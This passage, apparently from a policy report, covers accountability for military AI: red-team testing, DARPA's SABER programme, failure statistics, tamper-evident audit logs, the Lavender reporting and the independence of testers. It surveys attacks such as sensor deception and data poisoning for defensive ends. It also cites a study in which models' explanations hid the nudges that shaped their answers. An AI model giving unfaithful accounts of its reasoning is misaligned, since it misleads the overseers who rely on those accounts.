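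The team should report which software version it attacked, the conditions under which each attack worked, how often it worked, and how much time and computing power it needed. Sinha and colleagues make the team responsible for demonstrating a weakness and arguing fairly for how serious it is. The host must then work with the team on a remedy.

Weaknesses in AI systems are often harder to fix than those in ordinary software. Programmers can close many security holes by changing a few lines of code, but researchers have spent over a decade studying images that fool recognition software and have made little progress against them. A ministry may have to work around the weakness by adding a different kind of sensor, lengthening the abort window or forbidding use of the munition near busy roads.

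Finally, the team repeats its attacks on the modified system and tries new ones, because retraining a network to recognise one kind of vehicle can make it worse at recognising another. A contract that ends when the team delivers its report leaves this step out. SABER has a similar limit. DARPA will pass the red team's findings to the defending team, but the programme does not cover strengthening the systems.

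### The failures they look for

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who is best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception of sensors | An enemy alters what the sensors receive, and the software misidentifies an object | The developer, by combining different sensors |
| Jamming | The weapon loses its bearings, or the operator loses contact with it | The officials who approve what it does when contact fails |
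| Poisoned data | Someone corrupts the examples the software learns from | The developer and its data suppliers |
| Unfamiliar conditions | The terrain, weather or vehicles differ from those in training or testing | The tester, and the commander who chooses the area |
| Operator overload | The operator has too many alarms or too little time | Whoever sets the abort window and the number of weapons per operator |

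Unfamiliar conditions and operator overload can cause a disaster without any enemy involvement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how engineers can accidentally make conditions unfamiliar to a weapon. If they train it on many kinds of terrain but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, it may become worse at recognising targets in the tropics, even though its training included tropical terrain.

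Failures can also combine. Jamming might delay the picture by eight seconds, leaving the water-truck operator only seven to judge it. A team that tests the software one month and the operators another could miss this combined effect. Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's programme manager, says researchers know of separate ways to attack AI systems but have not fully explored how an enemy could combine them to cause real harm.

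If an enemy tricks a munition into hitting a civilian truck, the enemy deserves much of the blame. That does not clear an official who knew how easy the trick was and fielded the munition without any protection against it.

### Chatbots for military medicine

The Pentagon published the results of one of its few public AI red-team exercises in January 2025. Its Chief Digital and AI Office worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, to examine the possible use of chatbots in military medicine to summarise clinical notes and give medical advice. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts volunteered to write realistic requests about fictional patients and compare three well-known language models. The organisers hid the models' names from the volunteers to prevent bias.

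The volunteers reported over 800 potential weaknesses and biases, including some related to patients' demographics. The Pentagon gave few details about them and would not name the models, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025). It planned to turn the results into test sets for judging future products and to write a guide to help other parts of the department run similar exercises. The CDAO had already held an exercise in spring 2024 that paid participants a bounty, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

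This design's main strength is that the people looking for errors knew the work. A nurse is more likely than a programmer to notice a plausible but dangerous dose. The figure of 800 is hard to interpret because the Pentagon did not publish how many conversations the volunteers had or how many findings were duplicates. It would mean a potential problem in about one in ten conversations if they had 8,000, but one in a hundred if they had 80,000. Outsiders also cannot ask a developer what it did about its share of the findings, because the developers are anonymous.

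The exercise is only a partial model for testing weapons because nobody in it was imitating an enemy army. Organisers of a similar exercise for the water-truck munition could invite drone operators, lorry drivers and people who know the region's vehicles to look for pictures the software gets wrong. They would probably think of water trucks sooner than a team of computer scientists.

### SABER

DARPA announced SABER in March 2025 because researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could study the model. An attack that works there may fail in dust and bad light, or against a moving vehicle. As a result, the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER* programme page. The programme covers partly autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

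SABER is a two-year programme with four stages of experiments. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for the arms company BAE Systems in February 2026. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. The contract database HigherGov (2026) lists a SABER contract that runs until the end of January 2028, so the work is still under way. Many of the findings may stay secret because participants need DARPA's approval to publish.

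SABER concentrates on models that classify what they see or control a vehicle, and excludes large language models. That scope suits the water-truck munition, but American forces also use language models in targeting. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven targeting platform in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The medical exercise covered language models but not targeting, so neither programme tests language models used for targeting.

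### The assessment framework Congress ordered

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the fiscal 2026 defence act, orders an assessment framework that could make adversarial testing routine. The Pentagon had to set up the team responsible by 1 June 2026. It must choose lead organisations for different uses of AI by 1 January 2027, develop the framework by June 2027 and assess major systems by January 2028. It must also brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each of these four tasks.

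The framework must include testing procedures and security requirements, but the section does not mention red teams. The team writing the framework could require outsiders to test every targeting system by attacking it, or it could accept a developer's own test results. A separate section of the same act requires a security policy for all the department's AI that covers poisoned data and other risks, but having the policy does not guarantee that anyone will test for them.

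To count as major, a system must meet the threshold of 500 users a year, support military operations or other departmental functions, and be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious damage. Maven would probably meet all three conditions, but a munition with 60 trained operators would not.

The definition also excludes systems in research or testing that have not entered operational use. The compulsory assessment therefore mainly checks software that people already rely on, when a design is expensive to change. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, recommends adversarial tests before deployment instead. Basumallik and colleagues also worry about the long deadlines, since developers release new frontier models many times a year. A model the Pentagon adopted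 in January 2026 could be several versions out of date before anyone had to assess it.

### What 300 clean trials can prove

The earlier figure of 300 vehicles for testing the munition's false alarms comes from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* that still leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of no failures. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

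If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is still about 10 failures in every 1,000 uses. Testers would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one failure in 1,000. A red team that ran 20 trials a day for a week would have 140, which leaves a bound of about 2 per cent even if the system never fails.

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If engineers then retrain the software, the testers cannot drop the failed trial and keep the 299 successful ones, because those trials were of the old version. They have to start counting again from zero unless they can show that the retraining changed only the behaviour that caused the failure.

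The trials must also be independent. If the testers take 300 pictures of just 10 trucks on one sunny afternoon, they may learn little more than they would from 10 pictures. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26 per cent. An official who reads that the software passed 300 trials should ask how many different vehicles, places and days were involved.

### Why an enemy breaks the calculation

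The calculation is valid only if the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the weapon will meet. Trials can sample weather reasonably well, because weather does not change in response to the weapon's weaknesses. But an enemy who learns which conditions cause errors will try to produce them every time.

Suppose an unusual arrangement of objects always fools the software and occurs by chance in one out of 10,000 scenes. Testers who run 300 random trials have only about a 3 per cent chance of finding it. In ordinary use, the weakness would hardly matter. But if an enemy discovers the arrangement and can copy it cheaply, the weapon might fail on most of its flights over that enemy's territory. The tests would have accurately measured only how the weapon performs when no enemy is trying to make it fail.

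A red team's results do not give a weapon's failure rate, because the team chose the attacks. If 40 of its 50 attacks work, that does not mean the weapon will fail in 80 per cent of its missions. If none work, the ministry has learned only that this team failed with the time and access it had, and an enemy with two years and a captured munition might do better. SABER measures how much computing power its red team uses, which is useful because a weakness found in an afternoon is more alarming than one that takes a laboratory six months to find.

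A ministry therefore needs both operational tests and a red team, and Senator Kelly's bill would require both before certification.

### What a finding does to responsibility

A red team's report, like a known false-alarm rate, makes it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Someone who has read that the software confuses water trucks with launchers, and still sends the munition over a road full of water trucks without precautions, knowingly risks the drivers' lives.

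A red team's warning could also matter in court. A commander who had read it and ignored it might be reckless rather than negligent, which would meet the standard in the Galić judgment, though generally not the Rome Statute's. The warning would also affect the duty of precaution, because a commander who knows what the software confuses can have someone check for those errors.

A report has these effects only on the people who receive it. If the ministry classifies the findings so highly that operators cannot read them, operators are no more to blame than before, and whoever restricted the report has to justify doing so. Warnings can also get lost in a long report. A list of 800 possible weaknesses makes almost any accident foreseeable on paper, but a busy commander will not learn from it which five matter, so a team that wants its findings to prevent deaths has to rank them.

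Officials also have an incentive not to order red-team exercises, because without an embarrassing report on file they can say after a strike that nobody knew of the problem. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses this. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a company can count as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. But the doctrine does not cover an official who never thought of the failure that a red team might have found.

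A better remedy is to require adversarial testing and make a named person responsible for it, so that a missing report is evidence of neglect. Managers could still protect themselves by agreeing to a very narrow scope, so investigators should read the test's rules of engagement along with its findings.

A defence ministry could also reduce the penalty for finding problems by promising not to hold a bad result against the manager who commissioned the test. An American federal rule of evidence does something similar after accidents. It stops injured people from using a later repair to prove negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. The ministry's promise should not cover what the manager does after reading the result, because that would reduce the pressure to act on it.

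### If someone had deferred the fix

Suppose a red team tested the munition's software on 40 water trucks five months before the strike, and it labelled 6 of them as launchers. The programme manager read the report and put off the fix until the following year because retraining the network would have delayed deliveries.

In the water-truck case, the finding would show that the older software already made this mistake, so the update twelve days before the strike did not introduce it, though it may have made it worse. If the vehicles in the exercise were typical, a munition flying over a road with ten water trucks would raise one or two false alarms, and an operator would have 15 seconds after each to prevent a death.

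Deferring the fix was not necessarily wrong, because hurried retraining could have created new errors and enemy launchers might have killed many people while the force waited. But the manager did not need new software to warn operators about water trucks or to ban the munition from busy roads. If the manager did both and the commander ignored the ban, the commander bears most of the blame. If the manager filed the report and told nobody, the manager bears most of it, and the commander can truthfully say that the approved munition came without a warning.

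The operator's responsibility changes less than one might expect. An operator who had seen the warning would deserve some blame for letting the attack continue without looking for a water tank, but not if they had looked and still could not tell in 15 seconds.

The manager might reply that the update was supposed to include the fix. In that case, someone should have tested the new version on the same 40 trucks, which would have taken at most one of the twelve days available. The red team could have asked for that retest, and Sinha and colleagues encourage teams to follow up on what they report. The red team could not have grounded the munition, but the manager's superiors could have. If they knew that the software mistook 6 of the 40 water trucks for launchers and still put the delivery schedule first, they would deserve more of the blame than the manager who carried out their decision.

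## Audit trails and incident records

A programme manager who shelved a warning about water trucks could later deny having seen it. Investigators could disprove the denial only if someone had recorded who opened the report and when. They would also need records of the strike itself, because the explosion destroyed the data on board the munition and the operator may not remember those 15 seconds accurately.

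### Logs, audit trails, explanations and audits

A log is what a system records as it runs, mostly for the engineers who maintain it. A munition might log thousands of battery readings but nothing about what the operator's screen showed. An audit trail also records what people did, and is mainly for outside investigators.

Even a complete audit trail may not explain why the software gave a vehicle a particular label, because nobody can read the reasons off a neural network's weights. Investigators can sometimes manage without an explanation. If they have the original image and the same software, they can edit out a feature, such as a water tank, and see whether the score for that label falls.

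An audit compares a claim with the evidence. Kun treats audits as a way for a forum to get information, with discussion and sanction still to follow. The seven-stage scheme that Kun takes from Ojewale and colleagues goes only as far as "audit advocacy", in which auditors publicise their results so that others can press for change.

Auditors also need a claim specific enough to check. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the claim must first specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A human reviews every strike" does not specify these. A checkable version might state that, according to the control station's records, an operator had the image open for at least five seconds before every strike in March, and that a single exception would disprove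 the claim.

### The entries for the water-truck case

Investigators would need the image the software analysed, the software version, and the label with its score and threshold. They would also need to know what the operator saw and did, what order was in force, and what analysts later found at the site. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) adds a time and location to all such data. The clocks have to agree closely when the window is 15 seconds. If the munition's clock is three seconds ahead of the control station's, the operator may appear to have had 12 or 18 seconds.

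The audit trail should record the picture on the operator's screen separately, because the munition may have analysed a sharp image and sent a blurred, compressed copy over the radio. An inquiry that looked only at the sharp image could easily conclude that the operator was careless.

Suppose the force kept the following records.

| Time | Entry | What it shows about the people involved |
|---|---|---|
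| 12 days earlier | A technician installs version 4.2, which the programme office classed as a minor update. The file contains no retest. | The programme office let the update through without evidence of a retest. The tester and the approving officials had judged an earlier version. |
| 09:10:00 | The commander orders a two-hour search for launchers. The attached map shows a road through the area. | The commander had reason to expect civilian traffic. |
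| 10:42:07 | Version 4.2 labels a vehicle a launcher, with a score of 0.91 and a threshold of 0.85. | The developer's software made the mistake. Whoever set the threshold had accepted alarms at this level. |
| 10:42:08 | An alert appears on the operator's screen with the score above a small image. A 15-second countdown starts. | The operator had notice of the attack. The display's designers put the score first. |
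| 10:42:12 | The operator enlarges the image. | The operator made some attempt to check. |
| 10:42:23 | The countdown ends without an abort command. | The operator did not abort. The reason is unknown. |
| 08:30 the next day | An analyst identifies the wreck as a water truck. | The label was wrong. This entry alone does not place the fault with anyone. |

The operator enlarged the image, which makes it less likely that they simply trusted the score, though people sometimes open a picture to confirm what they already believe. The most damaging entries concern the programme office and the commander, and come before the munition detected the truck. If the force recorded only the 16 seconds from 10:42:07, almost every human action in the file would be the operator's, and it would be easy to treat the operator as a moral crumple zone.

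The saved image would also let investigators rerun the old and new versions of the software. If the software makes random choices, an exact replay may also require a record of them. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, credits an earlier system, CSAR, with solving this problem by logging both the inputs and the random choices.

Decision-support systems built on language models need further log entries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. That log would include the model's written reasoning, which investigators should treat with caution. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues nudged language models towards particular answers and found that the models' explanations rarely mentioned the nudge.

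### How a hash chain exposes tampering

Someone who fears blame may want to edit the record, so engineers try to make it tamper-evident, meaning that an edit leaves signs. A common method uses a hash function, which turns any record into a short code. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each record's code from that record and the previous code:

*code*ₙ = *H*(*record*ₙ, *code*ₙ₋₁)

A toy version calculates each new record's code by multiplying the previous code by 3, adding the number in the new record and keeping the last two digits. It starts from a previous code of 0. Someone who wants the operator to look negligent might then change the time allowed from 15 seconds to 45.

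| Record | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds allowed: 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Score: 91 | 36 | 26 |
| Threshold: 85 | 93 | 63 |

If the culprit edits the record but leaves its code at 15, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 45 and notice the change. If the culprit corrects that code too, the next one will no longer match, so every later code must be recalculated as well. In the toy version, someone could instead look for a different record with the same code, but real hash functions make that impractically hard.

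Because the function is public, the keeper of the file can recalculate the whole chain, and the new codes 45, 26 and 63 are consistent with one another. But the forgery would fail if an outsider, such as a court or an allied government, had received the original final code, 93. The outsider would not need to see any secrets, because a real code does not reveal the record behind it. Engineers usually add a random number to each record so that nobody can test guesses about its contents. A unit that lodges its codes once a day has up to a day to rewrite events before the outsider receives the codes.

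A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, every action followed the rules. The other includes one more action, which broke the rules and was never logged. The log is identical in both, so an auditor who reads only the log cannot tell which history is true. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026), who removed events from an AI agent's log about itself or added invented ones. The hash chain caught none of the 28 cases, while a log kept outside the agent's software caught all of them.

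Auditors can detect missing records by comparing the log with a record that someone else writes. If an armoury issued 40 munitions and took back 3, there should be records of 37 flights. An auditor who finds 36 knows that one is missing, even if the codes linking the log's entries are all correct. The armoury belongs to the same armed force, but its clerks have less reason to hide a bad strike than the unit that carried it out.

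Good records also protect people from false accusations. *AUDITA* describes an earlier system, PeerReview, in which computers sign every message they send, keep the messages in tamper-evident logs and have witnesses check them. The logs link a detected fault to the computer that caused it and can disprove false accusations against computers that worked correctly. Similarly, a commander who wrongly claimed to have warned the operator about water trucks would have to explain why neither side's records contained the warning.

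### From the ethical black box to defence proposals

Security researchers were designing tamper-evident logs in the 1990s, mainly to investigate break-ins. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, applied the idea of an aircraft's flight recorder to robots. Their box would continuously record sensor data and the robot's relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) called for the box to record the states of any software that checks the robot's actions against ethical rules, but left open which data to store, how often and how to protect privacy.

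*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a rehearsal of such an inquiry. Volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and other volunteers investigated it by interviewing witnesses and examining the black-box data. The investigators asked what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again, but not who was to blame. A military inquiry meant to assign blame would also have to examine, for example, what each person knew and had a duty to do.

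*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017), which concerns decisions by public bodies and companies, argues that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. An agency could instead lodge a cryptographic commitment to its decision rule in advance and later prove that it had applied that rule, without revealing it. A force could use this method to prove that the threshold was 0.85 on the day of the strike and that the same software handled every vehicle, but not that 0.85 was a sensible threshold.

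The choice of 15 seconds would not appear in either kind of record, because someone made it years before the flight. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) proposes that companies audit their AI systems internally during development and produce documents at each stage, from the system's intended use to its test results. In the water-truck case, these documents might include an engineer's objection to the short abort window and a manager's reason for overruling it.

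Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that the state run its own logging layer around commercial models. It would record which model and version the military used, the prompts, any human intervention and the outcome. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not build or test the system.

*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), starts from an Australian defence policy that requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each AI-enabled function and a document for every transfer of that role. They would enter each system in a registry and record, under a named officer, every automated decision, referral to a person and approval. This would help with the problem of many hands, since an investigator could see who was in charge of a munition on the day it was updated. But full black-box recording is optional in their design,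 and they leave its application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

Few laws require audit trails or incident records for weapons. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Senator Kelly's bill would require records for American autonomous weapons, as far as practicable. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes that carmakers already have to keep traceable records of vehicle software, while drones and robots have no equivalent requirement. It predicts that the first such rule across these fields will probably come only after an accident.

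### Why records go missing in war

Engineers armour an airliner's flight recorder to survive a crash, and rescuers search for it afterwards. A loitering munition destroys itself by design, often in enemy territory, so it must first transmit any data worth keeping by radio. If it took ten one-megabyte images a second for two hours, it would produce 72 gigabytes. Over a link of one megabit per second, a single image would take eight seconds to send and the full set nearly a week.

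A force could therefore transmit only the images that trigger an alarm. Investigators would then have the image that scored 0.91 but might never learn that the software had given the same truck 0.30 a moment earlier. Sending the score for every image, without the images themselves, would solve most of this problem and add little data, since each score takes up only a few bytes.

Jamming can prevent a munition from transmitting its records. Blycha and colleagues describe a fictional rescue drone that loses contact in the mountains, keeps following its mission rules and delivers its records when the link returns. But a munition that has hit its target cannot send its records later. The force could forbid attacks whenever the recorder cannot transmit, but an enemy could then prevent an attack by jamming the link. A less strict rule would let the munition attack without a link only in areas with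 almost no civilian traffic.

Records that survive may be secret. A cleared investigator may read them while the driver's family cannot, and a judge may have to decide a case on a summary written by the defence ministry. Suppliers have secrets too. Wei and Shu call it "audit asymmetry" when the state can see a model's behaviour only through its supplier's documents and interfaces. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the strike, which would make a replay impossible. To keep replays possible, a ministry's contract could require the supplier to deposit a working copy of every version the force uses.

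The force under scrutiny usually decides what to record, how long to keep the records and who may see them. Public discussion of a controversial strike may then depend on leaks and anonymous witnesses, as discussion of Israel's Lavender system has.

### Whether a logged approval proves human judgement

Lavender is software that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes it using testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of AI targeting. According to Fortune (2024), it gave people a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. At one stage, it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

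The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure it was a man. The officers knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

One person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve a list of 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch the error if Lavender had marked a woman but not if it had marked a male civilian. These figures only illustrate the scale, because officers did not necessarily approve a strike on everyone listed, and the 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of his own work.

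The Israeli military (IDF) denied the main claims. It told the *Guardian* that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. It also said commanders assessed the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target.

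Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. It says the important question is whether anyone properly analysed a name between Lavender flagging it and the strike. The IDF's reply mostly covers what its rules required, while the officers described what they did. Staff may ignore even a strict rule under pressure, so evidence that the rule existed does not show that they followed it.

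An approval log would not show whether the reviewer understood what they approved. It could contain a genuine name, time and decision even if the check took only 20 seconds. Zhao makes the same point about office software, where a logged confirmation shows that someone used an account to click a button, but not what that person understood. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) likewise concludes that logging can support human oversight but does not by itself satisfy the EU's legal duty to provide it.

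More detailed records could help show whether analysts used their own judgement. If they opened the underlying intelligence files, the computers that held the files may have logged it. A high rejection rate would suggest independent judgement, whereas an officer who approved 50 names in 17 minutes and rejected none would be hard to defend. Speed alone is weaker evidence, because an expert may recognise an obvious mistake immediately, and someone can look at a screen for ten minutes without thinking.

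A force could also test its officers' judgement directly. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans and count how many the screeners miss. A targeting unit could add 20 invented files about harmless people to every 1,000 and count how many its officers reject. Software would have to withdraw each invented file as soon as an officer approved it. If officers approved 18 of the 20, their other approvals would be poor evidence that they had verified the targets.

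### What later reporting added

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It warned that using them risked violations of the laws of war. This criticism of the tools applies however long an analyst spent on each name, although a careful analyst might have caught some of the errors.

In 2025, +972 Magazine and the *Guardian* jointly analysed figures from a classified Israeli database that recorded which militants were dead. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, it listed about 8,900 militants whom Israel believed it had killed by May 2025. The journalists calculated that at least 83 per cent of the people killed by then were civilians, a far higher share than Israeli officials had stated publicly. The calculation depends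 on how complete the database was, since any dead militant missing from it would count as a civilian. It also cannot show how many people died because of Lavender.

The documentary *NAZA*, which Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, premiered in Venice in September 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), it draws on accounts from 24 anonymous members of Israel's military and intelligence services. This group is much larger than the original six but may include some of them, and Abraham worked on both projects. In *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, Zlochin (2026) doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe and argues that the film presents a system designed to reduce casualties as deliberate mass killing.

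Counting witnesses cannot resolve that dispute. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published in 2024 by the British defence think tank RUSI, said that nobody could fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gave full access to its systems. The testimony is detailed enough to justify an investigation with that access, but it is weaker evidence of how a typical officer behaved throughout the war.

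*Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) describes how officers could approve thousands of attacks one at a time, each with its own justification, while nobody answered for the total number of deaths. Even perfect records of individual strikes would not solve this problem. Ben Daniel is a fierce critic of the war, but the point applies to any force that approves targets quickly. An auditor would need to examine the policy behind the approvals, including who set the acceptable error rate and the number of civilian deaths allowed per strike.

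### Learning from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The US aviation regulator set up a national reporting scheme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, as a neutral party, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names from the reports and publish the lessons. The regulator does not use the reports to punish people, except for accidents and crimes. It also normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

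The repository in Senator Kelly's bill would follow the aviation model as far as practicable, but the bill does not bar commanders from using an incident report to discipline the person who filed it. The public AI Incident Database has an entry on Lavender, but its editors rely on press reports and have no access to military files. A repository inside a defence ministry could hold the images, scores and version numbers.

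Promising confidentiality encourages people to report, but it can also make it harder to hold them responsible. If the water-truck operator admits to turning to another screen after enlarging the image, a strict confidentiality rule would keep that admission from a disciplinary board. Without the rule, the operator would probably say nothing, and the next operator would work at the same badly arranged desk. A commander who gave a reckless order could also abuse the scheme by quickly reporting it to avoid punishment.

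The US Air Force has long dealt with this conflict by holding two inquiries after serious aircraft accidents. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality and uses their statements only to prevent further accidents. A separate board prepares a report that the public and the courts can use. This second board receives the factual evidence, such as flight data and wreckage, but has to interview witnesses again without promising confidentiality.

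The same division would work for autonomous weapons. The operator's confidential account would go only to the safety inquiry, while the munition's audit trail would go to both inquiries. A disciplinary board could then see from the audit trail that the operator enlarged the image and did nothing more before the countdown ended. Protection should cover only what someone volunteers, so that a commander could not hide an order by reporting it. A strike that kills a civilian should always lead to a disciplinary inquiry, because the aviation scheme does not protect people from the consequences of an accident either.

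Near misses need less protection, and analysts can find many of them without waiting for someone to report them. The control station already records every abort command and the image that prompted it. Analysts could review all the aborts each week and compare those from before and after a software update. They should be careful when comparing units by their number of voluntary reports, since a unit that files more may simply be more honest.

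Suppose operators in three units had each aborted an attack on a water truck in the twelve days after the update. Each might have thought it an odd mistake and gone back to work. An analyst who saw the three images together, all from version 4.2, would have had good reason to ask for the munition to be grounded. If the analyst asked and a superior refused, the record of that refusal would be more useful to investigators than a record of anything the fourth operator did in 15 seconds.

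## Independence from the chain of command

An analyst who wants to withdraw a faulty munition has to persuade a superior in the same force, who may have approved it or need it for an operation next week. Lawyers, testers and ethics advisers face the same difficulty when the people they examine also control their budgets and promotions.

Officials often call a board or a tester independent without explaining what they mean. The claim is easier to check by asking who appoints and dismisses the members or testers, who pays for their work, what they may see, whether they may publish their findings, whether they can stop a system, and whether their careers are safe if they report bad news.

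A body can be independent in some respects but not others. Axon's board members could publicly explain why they objected to armed drones, but they had no veto. The outside members of Britain's panel had jobs outside the ministry but saw only what it chose to show them. The red team in Millennium Challenge operated freely at first but lost that freedom after it started winning.

### Six bodies compared

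The table applies the six questions to American bodies, except for the ethics panel, which follows the British model.

| Body | Who appoints and dismisses | Who pays | What it may see | May it publish? | Can it stop a system? | Are careers safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review | The president, with Senate consent to appointments | The Pentagon | Whatever the department knows about the weapon | No | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives the review | No; the president can dismiss the officials |
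| Ministry ethics panel | The ministry | The ministry | What the ministry shows it | Only through the ministry | No | Mostly; outside members have other jobs |
| Service red team | The service | The service | What the agreed scope covers | Rarely | No | No; the service decides promotions |
| DOT&E | The president, with Senate consent; the president must give Congress reasons for a dismissal | The Pentagon, from a separate account that Congress funds | Test plans and results | By law, in a yearly report | It can delay a major programme by rejecting the test plan | Only partly; the secretary cut most posts in 2025 |
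| Inspector general | The president, with Senate consent; Congress must get 30 days' notice of a dismissal | The Pentagon, from a separate account that Congress funds | Almost everything, but the secretary can block some sensitive inquiries | Yes, apart from secrets | No | Only partly; the president dismissed one in 2025 |
| Legislature's auditor (GAO) | The president, with Senate consent; only Congress can remove the head | Congress | Most records, though agencies sometimes resist | Yes, apart from secrets | No | Yes; the head serves 15 years |

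The officials who can refuse a weapon work for the government that wants it, while GAO's auditors are well protected but can only write reports. This is partly deliberate, because voters can remove a government that equips its forces badly but could not remove an auditor with a veto. It is more realistic to leave the decision with officials and give someone they cannot dismiss enough access to expose bad decisions.

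The law does not always protect inspectors general in practice. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without the required notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Even so, in December 2025 the Pentagon's acting inspector general published a report that criticised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for sending details of a planned strike over the messaging app Signal.

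Congress now has less room to strengthen such protections. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended a ninety-year-old arrangement that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). The government has also created a category of career employees it can dismiss at will. If it put weapons testers in that category, they would have more reason to soften their findings.

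The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* describes concern in Congress over Hegseth's reported moves to block promotions and remove senior officers early, often without much explanation. Nothing suggests that he did this over an AI test, but an officer on a red team might still think about those cases before signing a damaging report.

### The Pentagon's chief weapons tester

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has the strongest legal position of any tester in the department. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests, according to a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Until then, the armed services had been judging the weapons they themselves wanted to buy.

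The law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 139*, requires the president to choose a civilian director based on fitness for the job, regardless of party. According to the text on CustomsMobile, the director can take concerns directly to the secretary or deputy secretary without anyone else's approval. A summary by PolicyRisk adds that the president's budget must list the office's spending separately, and that Congress must receive an unclassified version of any classified report.

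For major programmes, a service cannot begin operational tests until the director approves the plan, or move to full production until it has the director's findings. The director cannot ban a weapon, but a service that wants one quickly has a strong reason to fix the problems the office raises.

All this separates the director from the Army, Navy and Air Force, but much less from the secretary of defense, because the director's office is part of the secretary's own, as FedLexGraph's *Chapter 4* shows. That weakness mattered little while secretaries valued an outside opinion of what the services told them.

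### The staff cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. In his memo, quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*, he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing weapons delivery. He estimated the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

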